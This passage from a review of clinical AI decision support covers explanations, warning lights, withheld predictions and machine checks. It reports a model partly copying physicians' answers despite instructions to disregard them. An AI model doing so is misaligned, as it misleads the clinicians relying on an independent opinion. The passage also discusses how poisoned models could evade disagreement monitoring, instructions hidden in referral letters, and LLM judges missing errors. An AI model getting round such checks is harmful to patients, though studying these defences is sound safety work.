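Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. Some of the people counted as deferential may simply have found the photographs difficult. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of the two or three misleading cases wrong.

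Physicians gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written rationales (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance. Rationales did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The resistance was weaker among those who saw the AI's reasons before making a diagnosis.

Radiologists seem at first to have benefited much more from written reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step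 reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with plain output.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their figures for wrong advice don't support this:

| Format | Wrong cases out of 20 | How often radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 5 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
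| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses (first on the list) | 7 | 63.3% to 80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from the AI being right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason that way. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, that extra case could explain up to 4.5 of the points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But they found no significant benefit from it when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

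The result for the list of diagnoses is more striking, because doctors routinely make such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from considering a sixth. However, the AI was wrong on partly different cases in each format, and some errors may have been harder to spot.

Specialists can benefit from explanations written in their own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations like those a dermatologist might give than with predictions alone. The improvement did not depend on their experience. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), had found more trust and confidence but no significant gain in accuracy.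 The dermatologists in the later study may have caught more of the AI's errors or only accepted more of its correct advice.

Some trials could not have detected that difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would have done very well.

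### Why the results disagree

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made it worse. Four differences between the studies could explain much of this variation, but researchers have tested some of them more than others.

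| Difference | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Xu and colleagues, with students and physicians on the same task | Students deferred more, by an imperfect measure |
| Format | Xu and colleagues; Spitzer and colleagues; the experiment with boxes and typical examples | Large differences with right advice; with wrong advice, written rationales misled the public most and lists misled radiologists most |
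| Task | Spitzer and colleagues, with easier and harder cases | A similar pattern in both; no comparison across different kinds of task |
| Something the clinician can check | None of these experiments directly | Indirect evidence only |

Expertise helps clinicians judge an explanation, but experts also have more correct answers that they might abandon because of a bad one. In Khanna's experiment, able students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice, while weaker, overconfident students gained overall. A bad explanation may mislead a good doctor with reasonable doubts, even if it might not sway an experienced doctor with a firm diagnosis.

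The task affects both how much people can lose and what they can check. A physician looking at a photograph of a rash has little except general knowledge to test an explanation against. Mrs Marsh's doctor has laboratory results, a heart tracing and a patient who can answer questions. Most of the experiments gave participants much less information than that, so they may underestimate how useful an explanation could be on a ward, if the doctor has time to use the extra information.

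Being able to check something specific is probably the most important of the four. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that classifies how far a cancer has spread, offers some support for this. When an explanation was tied to visible lesions, radiologists could check each lesion and find local errors, but they could not use the explanation to judge the logic of the overall classification. They most trusted a different format, which resembled their own clinical reasoning.

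A direct test would show doctors the same wrong "low risk" rating for Mrs Marsh with one of two reasons. The first, "troponin normal", is false, and doctors could see that in her test results. The second, "symptoms more typical of indigestion", is a judgement that nothing in her record could settle. If explanations help because doctors can check them, many more doctors should reject the rating when they see the troponin reason, and anyone trying to mislead them would choose the indigestion reason.

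## Which ways of displaying AI advice reduce the harm from errors?

An explanation leaves the clinician to find the error. Designers can also have the software mark advice that is likely to be wrong, hide that advice, or show advice only after the clinician has recorded an opinion. Suppose the software wrongly rates Ellen Marsh "low risk". Her doctor might see the rating beside a red light, see a message that the software is giving no estimate, or have to enter an estimate before the rating appears. Warnings did well in one small trial, and alerts that appear after the clinician's own judgement have the most encouraging results from patient care. Each design also has drawbacks, and their size depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

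### Warning signals

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi's group tested a signal meant to help doctors with limited time choose which AI recommendations to check. The group's earlier trial had shown that planted errors mislead doctors trained to use AI. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

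A randomly chosen group of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, the average of confidence ratings from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would set the light's colour. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so only two of the three ratings came from other models.

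| Average confidence | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests | Red |
| Above that accuracy but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

A single low rating can turn the light red. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%, and two models rate a recommendation at 95% while a third rates it at 60%, the average is about 83% and the light is red.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small, or nearly as large as the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in the group's earlier trial. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, so they had time to act on a red light.

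The signal fails if all the models make the same error. Suppose each of three models gives a high rating to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, all three will give a high rating to the same wrong recommendation 0.8% of the time. If their errors have a common cause, the figure could be close to 20%. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same medical literature, and in a hospital they would be given the same record. If the nurse had swapped Mrs Marsh's blood tube, nothing in that record would indicate to any of them that "low risk" was wrong.

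The trial was probably an easy test of the traffic light because the models were rating errors that the researchers had planted. In a hospital, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own errors, and whatever led it to a wrong answer could also make it confident in that answer.

The physicians saw either both cues or neither, so it is unclear which one helped. The general accuracy figure may have made them check everything more carefully, or the light may have led them to the right cases. The difference matters to hospitals because the accuracy figure is easy to display, while the light requires three model ratings for every recommendation. In Skitka's flight experiment, a constant "Verify" message made no difference, which hints that the light helped more. Separating the two effects would take four groups of physicians: one shown the figure, one the light, one both and one neither.

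Warnings can also lead doctors to reject good advice. The 7.6-point gain already allows for that, but only for a setting in which half the recommendations were wrong. Let *a* be the average gain on the flawed cases and *b* the average loss on the sound ones. With three cases of each kind,

(*a* − *b*)/2 = 7.6

If *b*, the loss on sound advice, is one point, then *a*, the gain on wrong advice, is 16.2 points. If the software were wrong 5% of the time instead of 50%, the average change in score would be 0.05 × 16.2 − 0.95 × 1, or about −0.1 points. A one-point loss on sound advice would therefore cancel the whole average benefit. A hospital might still want the warnings if the errors they prevent are dangerous.

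A red light is also less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights will mark a wrong recommendation, but if only 5% are wrong, 30% of red lights will. Doctors who learn that most red lights are false alarms may begin to ignore them, which is how alert fatigue develops. The trial's six cases were too few for that to happen.

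### Withholding doubtful outputs

A system that uses selective prediction withholds its output when it is likely to be wrong, so that clinicians can't follow the error. Researchers have mostly evaluated this design in simulations, which assume that clinicians who get no prediction decide as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

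The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the team's experiment with heat maps. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could need any combination of these or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the screen showed a score for each of the three diseases. For the other 134, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

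The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions recovered five of the 12 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw wrong ones. All of the improvement came from a drop in unneeded treatments (commission errors), which returned to the level without AI. Clinicians missed needed treatments (omission errors) as often when they saw no prediction as when they saw a wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in acute respiratory failure.

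They suggest two reasons why clinicians did not treat a missing AI score as neutral. Clinicians may have taken it to mean the disease was absent, even though they'd had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The diseases that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for others.

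When a system withholds uncertain predictions, a withheld prediction still carries information, but clinicians seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Predictions are most uncertain when the chance of disease is about 50%, which is well above the usual probability for most diseases. A withheld prediction should therefore often make a doctor more suspicious that the patient has the disease.

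Withholding wrong predictions may help clinicians more if they have used decision support before. The 78 clinicians with that experience lost nine points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions and regained all nine when the screen withheld those predictions. The 181 without it lost 12 points and regained three. The experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, so experience may not be the cause.

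The experiment gave withholding an advantage that no real system has, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 10% of cases and catches 80% of its errors by withholding a fifth of its predictions. Then eight of every 20 withheld predictions are wrong, and the other 12 would have been useful.

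Whether that is a good trade depends on how clinicians respond to silence. Let *s* be the accuracy gained by withholding a wrong prediction and *l* the accuracy lost by withholding a correct one. Withholding helps on average only if the share of withheld predictions that are wrong is greater than

*l*/(*l* + *s*)

In the heat-map experiment, predictions from the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which gives a rough value for useful advice.

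| Effect of silence | *s* | *l* | Share that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide as they would without AI | 12 points | 2.9 points | 19% |
| Silence lowers accuracy by 7 points, as in the table above | 5 points | 9.9 points | 66% |

The hypothetical system, with 40% of its withheld predictions wrong, looks worthwhile in a simulation that assumes withholding a prediction doesn't affect clinicians' decisions. When the simulation includes the measured effect of withholding, the system does more harm than good. These limits are uncertain, because the seven-point drop was not statistically significant and the 2.9 points concern diagnoses rather than treatments. But they show how much a simulation's results can depend on an assumption about clinicians' behavior.

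### Judging before or after the AI

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare it with an independent answer, and has reason to check if the two disagree.

Xu and colleagues tested both orders in their skin study. Some of the primary care physicians first diagnosed each photograph without the AI, then revised their answer with its help. Others saw the AI's suggestion with the photograph from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the software hid the suggestion.

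Seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of "deferential" physicians, those who were right only when the AI was. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who saw a written rationale. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy, which was two percentage points lower among physicians who saw the advice first, with a confidence interval from nine points lower to five points higher.

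These findings are compatible because the AI was right in about 79% of cases, so the gains from deferring to it could offset the losses. According to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when that advice was wrong. The remedy proposed in Zewe's account of the study is to require users to give a diagnosis first, then have the AI suggest other conditions to consider.

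Results from a trial with a stronger AI pointed slightly the other way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using only ordinary resources such as medical databases, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The system was designed to compare the two opinions in a table that listed agreements, disagreements and the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Physicians could question the AI before giving a final answer.

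| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 82% |
| AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the answers that physicians in the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI, not from a separate group. Physicians scored higher than that with the AI, whether they saw it first or second. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

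That advantage is not good evidence that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians without it, so almost anything that made them follow it more closely would raise their average. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence of how physicians in either group would have handled a dangerous one. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they read the AI's opinion and rose in 52.

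The trial also revealed a problem with asking for the doctor's answer first. When the AI received that answer, it partly copied it, despite instructions to disregard it, which is another case of sycophancy. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not.

A fairly simple way to keep the doctor's and the AI's opinions from influencing each other before they are compared is to have the software run the AI on the patient's record alone, store the result and display it once the doctor has committed to an answer. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, because their physicians pasted in the case together with their own answers.

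Withholding AI advice until the clinician has committed to an answer is harder during a live conversation with a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, reports a sign of overreliance.

### Which designs have been tested on patients?

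The experiments with the traffic light, withheld predictions and the order of judgements all used written or photographed cases. Two large studies tested related designs in patient care, but neither deliberately added errors to the AI advice, which would have been unethical.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from 2021 to 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram and could choose to use a viewer with AI. The AI labelled 59% of mammograms "normal" and used a delayed alert, called the "safety net", for a second group it classed as highly suspicious. It gave no prediction for the remaining 39% or so.

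The safety net showed an alert, with the suspicious area marked, only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal that the AI had rated suspicious. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to further tests for 541 women and cancer diagnoses for 204. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have found some of them.

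Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, without calling more women back for tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not randomly assigned, although the researchers adjusted for differences between them. The alerts were rare, at about one for every 117 women, and one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which helps explain why radiologists still took them seriously.

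Unlike the alerts, the "normal" labels were visible to radiologists before they read the images. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with that label. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classed as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The gap could be due to chance or to differences between the groups, and a shortfall of about 16 cancers is also small compared with the 204 found through alerts. But a gap like this could also appear if the "normal" label made radiologists less watchful, so the label deserves a separate test.

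The second study, in Kenya, tested AI advice on the clinician's own notes and plan. *AI Consult*, a tool built into the record system of Penda Health's clinics, runs in the background while a clinician writes. It shows green when no action is needed, yellow for advice and red for a problem that the clinician must review before continuing (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). The traffic light in Qazi's trial marked possible errors by the AI, but this one marks the clinician's.

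In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a decision support tool that used GPT-4o. Among 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Patients in the two groups were unevenly distributed across the 16 clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

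Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the reviewed alerts, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts unjustified. Mandatory review can make clinicians open an alert without ensuring that they use good advice. This may be one reason the tool did not clearly improve patients' outcomes, and another may be that there were few treatment failures to prevent.

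### What does the extra step cost?

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice averaged 57 seconds longer per case than those who saw it first. That difference could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For 20 patients a day, the extra time would be 19 to 31 minutes.

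An alert that appears only after a possible mistake takes much less of clinicians' time. German radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that triggered a safety-net alert and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. If each alert added about 70 seconds, the 2,233 alerts added 43 hours, or roughly 13 minutes for each cancer diagnosis they led to. This estimate excludes the time spent on further tests for 337 women who turned out not to have cancer. In Kenya, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, though Agweyu and colleagues found slightly longer consultations with it.

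Small inconveniences in an AI viewer can lead clinicians to work where its alerts can't appear. Some German radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, where the safety net couldn't alert them. They switched because the other software could enlarge all four images at once, and because using the same viewer as their colleagues made it easier to discuss suspicious findings. As a result, the safety net was missing from some of the mammograms for which it was most useful.

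Hospitals could reserve the slower designs for decisions in which an error would be dangerous and hard to reverse, such as whether to send home a patient with chest pain. Asking for the doctor's own estimate first would add a minute or two to a visit that may already include a three-hour wait for a second troponin test. Doctors who had to give an estimate before every repeat prescription would probably enter something hurried and meaningless.

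## What can be checked by machine before and after display?

A warning helps only if the clinician responds to it well, so a hospital can also have software look for wrong output and block it, even when no clinician suspects a problem. Before display, software can test the whole path from record to screen with invented patients, compare a score with a reference calculation, reject implausible inputs or have a second model check the first. After display, it can log what clinicians saw, compare drafts with the final record and watch for changes over time. These checks catch many ordinary software faults, but they are much weaker against false data, bad clinical reasoning and targeted attacks.

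### Testing with invented patients

Each hospital sets up its own record system, so even thorough testing by a supplier may not show how its product behaves in a particular hospital. The Leapfrog Group, which rates the safety of American hospitals, runs a test that covers the local set-up. Staff enter 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the live system, with ages, diagnoses and laboratory results. Prescribers then order unsafe drugs for them and write down any warnings that appear. The score is the share of unsafe orders that trigger the right warning. Almost 3,000 hospitals used the test in 2024.

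Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, used a 2018 version of the test to compare Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug-safety rules, with hospitals' installations of it. Medi-Span scored 94% when tested on its own with every warning switched on. Hospitals that used it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%.

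| Type of unsafe order | Medi-Span alone | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
| Could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals, so the researchers attribute most of the difference to local settings. Not every missing warning is a fault, because hospitals switch some off to reduce alert fatigue, but few would knowingly let through a fifth of potentially fatal orders. The overall score doesn't count needless warnings, so it favours a product with everything switched on. Some of the researchers work for Medi-Span's maker.

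Test patients have to go through the same steps as new patients. In Boston, a changed drug code stopped the thyroid reminder for patients newly prescribed the drug, but patients already on it kept the old code. A test patient created before the change would also have kept the old code, so the reminder would have passed every test for three years. The Leapfrog test avoids this problem because prescribers enter new orders.

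### When should software block a score?

Suppose a hospital wants to test the software that estimates Ellen Marsh's risk. All the numbers in this example are invented. Staff calculate the right answer for four test patients with a reference tool, a separate copy of the model into which they type the values by hand. Every night, a program enters the same four patients into the record system as new arrivals and reads the displayed risk. Let *r* be the reference result and *d* the displayed one. The program blocks the score for all patients if

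|*d* − *r*| > 0.5 percentage points

or if *d* and *r* fall on opposite sides of 5%, the cut-off for "low risk".

| Test patient | Reference | Displayed | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal troponin | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 | Pass |
| Raised troponin, old test code | 18.0% | 18.1% | 0.1 | Pass |
| Raised troponin, new test code | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.0 | Block |
| Slightly raised troponin | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.3 | Block |

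The software doesn't recognise the laboratory's new troponin test and has used a normal value instead. The hospital would have missed this fault without the patient who has the new test code. The last patient's score is within the tolerance, but the screen would wrongly show her as "low risk".

A tolerance of 0.05 percentage points would block a correct score over harmless rounding. With a tolerance of 20 points, the 5% cut-off would still stop the coding fault, but a 30% risk displayed as 12% would pass. Even 0.5 points is loose for small risks, since a displayed 0.2% would pass when the correct risk was 0.6%.

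The program blocks the score instead of adding a warning because clinicians can ignore warnings, as some did with the red alerts in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues. But a block leaves every doctor without the score until someone repairs it.

The reference tool must not share the record system's code table, or both will show 3%. The online version of QRISK2 met this condition, since it gave correct results while the version in SystmOne did not.

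For a simple formula, the hospital could run the reference calculation for every real patient as well. This would detect an intruder's change to one patient's score on its way to the screen, but not a change to the troponin result itself, because both calculations would use the false value.

### Rules for inputs and outputs

Software can block a risk calculation when the troponin is missing and reject physically impossible values. It can also compare the patient's identity number across documents, which is better left to a simple rule than to an LLM. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites an experiment in which six LLMs made 1.2 million requests to record systems and often failed to detect mismatched patient identities.

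Abtahi recommends designs that make impossible outputs easy to detect. One example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 landmarks and eight measurements. If a corrupted model put a landmark where no face could have one, a simple check of the coordinates would find it. An attacker could avoid that check with a wrong measurement that is anatomically possible.

Wu and colleagues used software to check written advice from LLMs against rules. The rules covered the format, the required information, the consistency of the answers, and whether the model had exceeded its authority or misused its tools. The software tried to repair any output that failed, and if that didn't work, it withheld the output and referred the case to a clinician. The largest test used 2,935 scenarios based on 645 encounters at three hospitals. Without the checks, the open-weight model Llama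 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of cases. With them, none of the displayed outputs broke a rule, and 98% of outputs were still displayed.

That zero is partly by design, because the software withholds whatever fails its rules. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 outputs without knowing which had passed. Of the 30 that had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, and two of those could have been catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, and the rules did not cover this kind of clinical reasoning. With one reviewer and 30 outputs, the true share of harmful advice could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

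### Safety reminders in the model's instructions

Hospitals can also add a reminder to the model's instructions, which the clinician doesn't see. A study led by Mount Sinai, published in September 2026, tested brief reminders on 20 open-weight models. The models received unsafe instructions and chose from a list of safe and potentially harmful actions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The reminders encouraged them to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

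The study ran 601 prepared cases repeatedly under different conditions, producing more than 10 million model outputs. It did not measure patient outcomes or how often harmful decisions occur in hospitals. Wu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as finding that social pressure in the prompt raised harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. If it is the same experiment, the reminders offset most of the effect of the pressure, but the models still erred about as often as they did without pressure.

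The models were also inconsistent. When the same case was run ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of these sets. One good answer on a test case is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer well again. If a model makes a harmful choice in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and a hospital needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

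### Can a second model check the first?

LLM judges, which rate another model's output, are attractive because they are fast. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini that rated each summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed well with physicians' scores (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted an AI system's answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and matched physicians 93.1% of the time.

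LLM judges do much worse at finding false statements than at rating relevance. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had 18 radiologists and six open-weight judges rate 180 summaries of Russian patient records. Agreement between judges and radiologists was measured by a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 for relevance, rated on a five-point scale, and from 0.37 to 0.55 for hallucinations. With two sets of ratings, this coefficient is about 0.5 when the ratings are unrelated, so even the relevance scores show weaker agreement than they appear to. Hallucinations were rated yes or no, which produces many ties and can lower the coefficient, so the exact level of agreement on them is uncertain.

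One LLM judge approved a summary containing a fabricated mention of alcohol abuse. Another said a chest X-ray was missing from a record that contained it. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot from the same Moscow centre, found that two judges each caught only two of the nine hallucinations that experts had found. A summary took 25 seconds to write on average, but the judges took 85 and 200 seconds to rate one, which is a long wait before display.

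The Moscow judges were small enough to run on two graphics cards, and larger models may do better. The tasks also differed. A judge can give a summary a sensible score for overall quality but miss a false sentence in it, and that sentence may matter more for patient safety than the score.

Adding AI judges doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes four judges, from four companies, that rated whether AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 answers. When the judges disagreed with human ratings, they were too lenient 54 times and too strict 11 times. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little.

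Majority voting can increase the share of hallucinations missed. If three judges each miss 78% of hallucinations, as in the Moscow pilot, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 87%. A hospital could flag a summary whenever any judge objects, which would reduce the share missed to 47%. But if each judge also objects to 10% of sound summaries, the hospital would flag 27% of those. Judges from the same model family may make some of the same errors, so extra judges would help even less. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may approve errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise.

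### Watching for disagreement between models

Abtahi proposes using several models in a different way, to detect data poisoning. In the proposed system, MEDLEY, a hospital would run models from different suppliers, along with older versions of its current model, on the same patients. It would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients.

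The pattern of disagreements between two models matters more than the total. Suppose two models assess 10,000 patients a month and normally disagree about 400. If someone poisons one model so that it gives wrong answers for 20 more patients, a total of 420 would look normal, because chance alone moves the count by about 20 in a typical month. But if all 20 belong to a group of 100 patients in which the models normally disagree about four, the rise from four to 24 is easy to see, provided the hospital is monitoring that group.

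If both models learned from the same poisoned data, they may give the same wrong answers, which would leave the number of disagreements at 400. Abtahi argues that models with different designs, training methods and data origins are unlikely to have the same weakness. But products from different suppliers may still be built on the same base model, and a fault planted in that model can survive later training.

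Comparison with older versions has a similar weakness. Under the proposal, if the current models all give the same answer but older versions give a different one, the likely explanation is a legitimate change, such as new medical knowledge. Poisoned data in all the current models' training sets would produce the same pattern. MEDLEY is also untested as a defence against poisoning. Abtahi calls it a conceptual framework and lists its cost, false-alarm rate and burden on clinicians as open questions.

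### What to keep after display

A useful log contains the model's version, its full input, its raw output, the exact text on the screen, the clinician's edits and the version that entered the record. Comparing the raw output with the displayed text would reveal whether a column had cut off half a sentence or an intruder had changed the text before display. Keeping the full input would preserve any instructions hidden in a referral letter, provided the attacker can't alter the log.

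*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping such detailed logs. It tested whether LLM judges could find eight types of clinical error planted in the actions of AI agents working in a record system. Some errors did not show in the agents' final answers, and the judges needed to see the record system's actual responses to detect them. Seeing the agents' reasoning as well helped the judges little.

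Comparing the unedited draft with the final record can reveal recurring errors. If clinicians keep deleting the same kind of sentence, developers know what to fix. The comparison can't find errors that clinicians overlooked. It also would have shown no change to the London man's false diagnosis, because the staff member corrected the draft but saved the original text. A log of each edit would have shown the correction.

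Software can find more errors by comparing both versions with the source data. If Mrs Marsh's summary includes "second troponin normal" and the laboratory has only one result, a program can flag the sentence even though the doctor left it in. Such checks are easy for tests and dates, but much harder for a judgement such as "symptoms typical of indigestion".

Hospitals can also monitor drift, meaning gradual or sudden changes in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. Suppose the software rates 60% of a hospital's 40 daily chest-pain patients "low risk". Chance moves that share by about eight points from day to day. If the laboratory's new test code causes troponin results to go missing and the share rises to 85%, staff should notice within a few days. If they also counted missing troponin results, they would find the problem on the first morning. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000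 would barely change either figure. Abtahi notes that the US regulator's guidance focuses on drift in performance and contains little about resistance to attack.

### When the reference contains the AI's own errors

Testing an AI's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its output against. Expert labels are expensive, so a hospital might have the AI draft them and ask clinicians to correct the drafts. Any error the clinicians miss stays in the labels, and it counts as a correct answer when the hospital tests the AI against them.

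Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers correct a third of its errors, about the share that physicians caught in Biro's experiment with patient messages. The finished reference is still wrong in 6.7% of cases. The AI disagrees with it only in the 3.3% of cases that reviewers corrected, so the AI appears to be 96.7% accurate when its true accuracy is 90%. A perfect competitor would disagree with the reference wherever the reference is wrong and score 93.3%, so a hospital comparing the two scores would choose the worse product.

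*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter, although its labels did not come from AI drafts. In this crossover study, 51 Hungarian high-school students labelled 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without an AI, in separate sessions at least 28 days apart. The AI had been trained on labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays. The researchers scored the students' answers against those public labels, then against labels from a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees. The panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify.

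| Reference | Images scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

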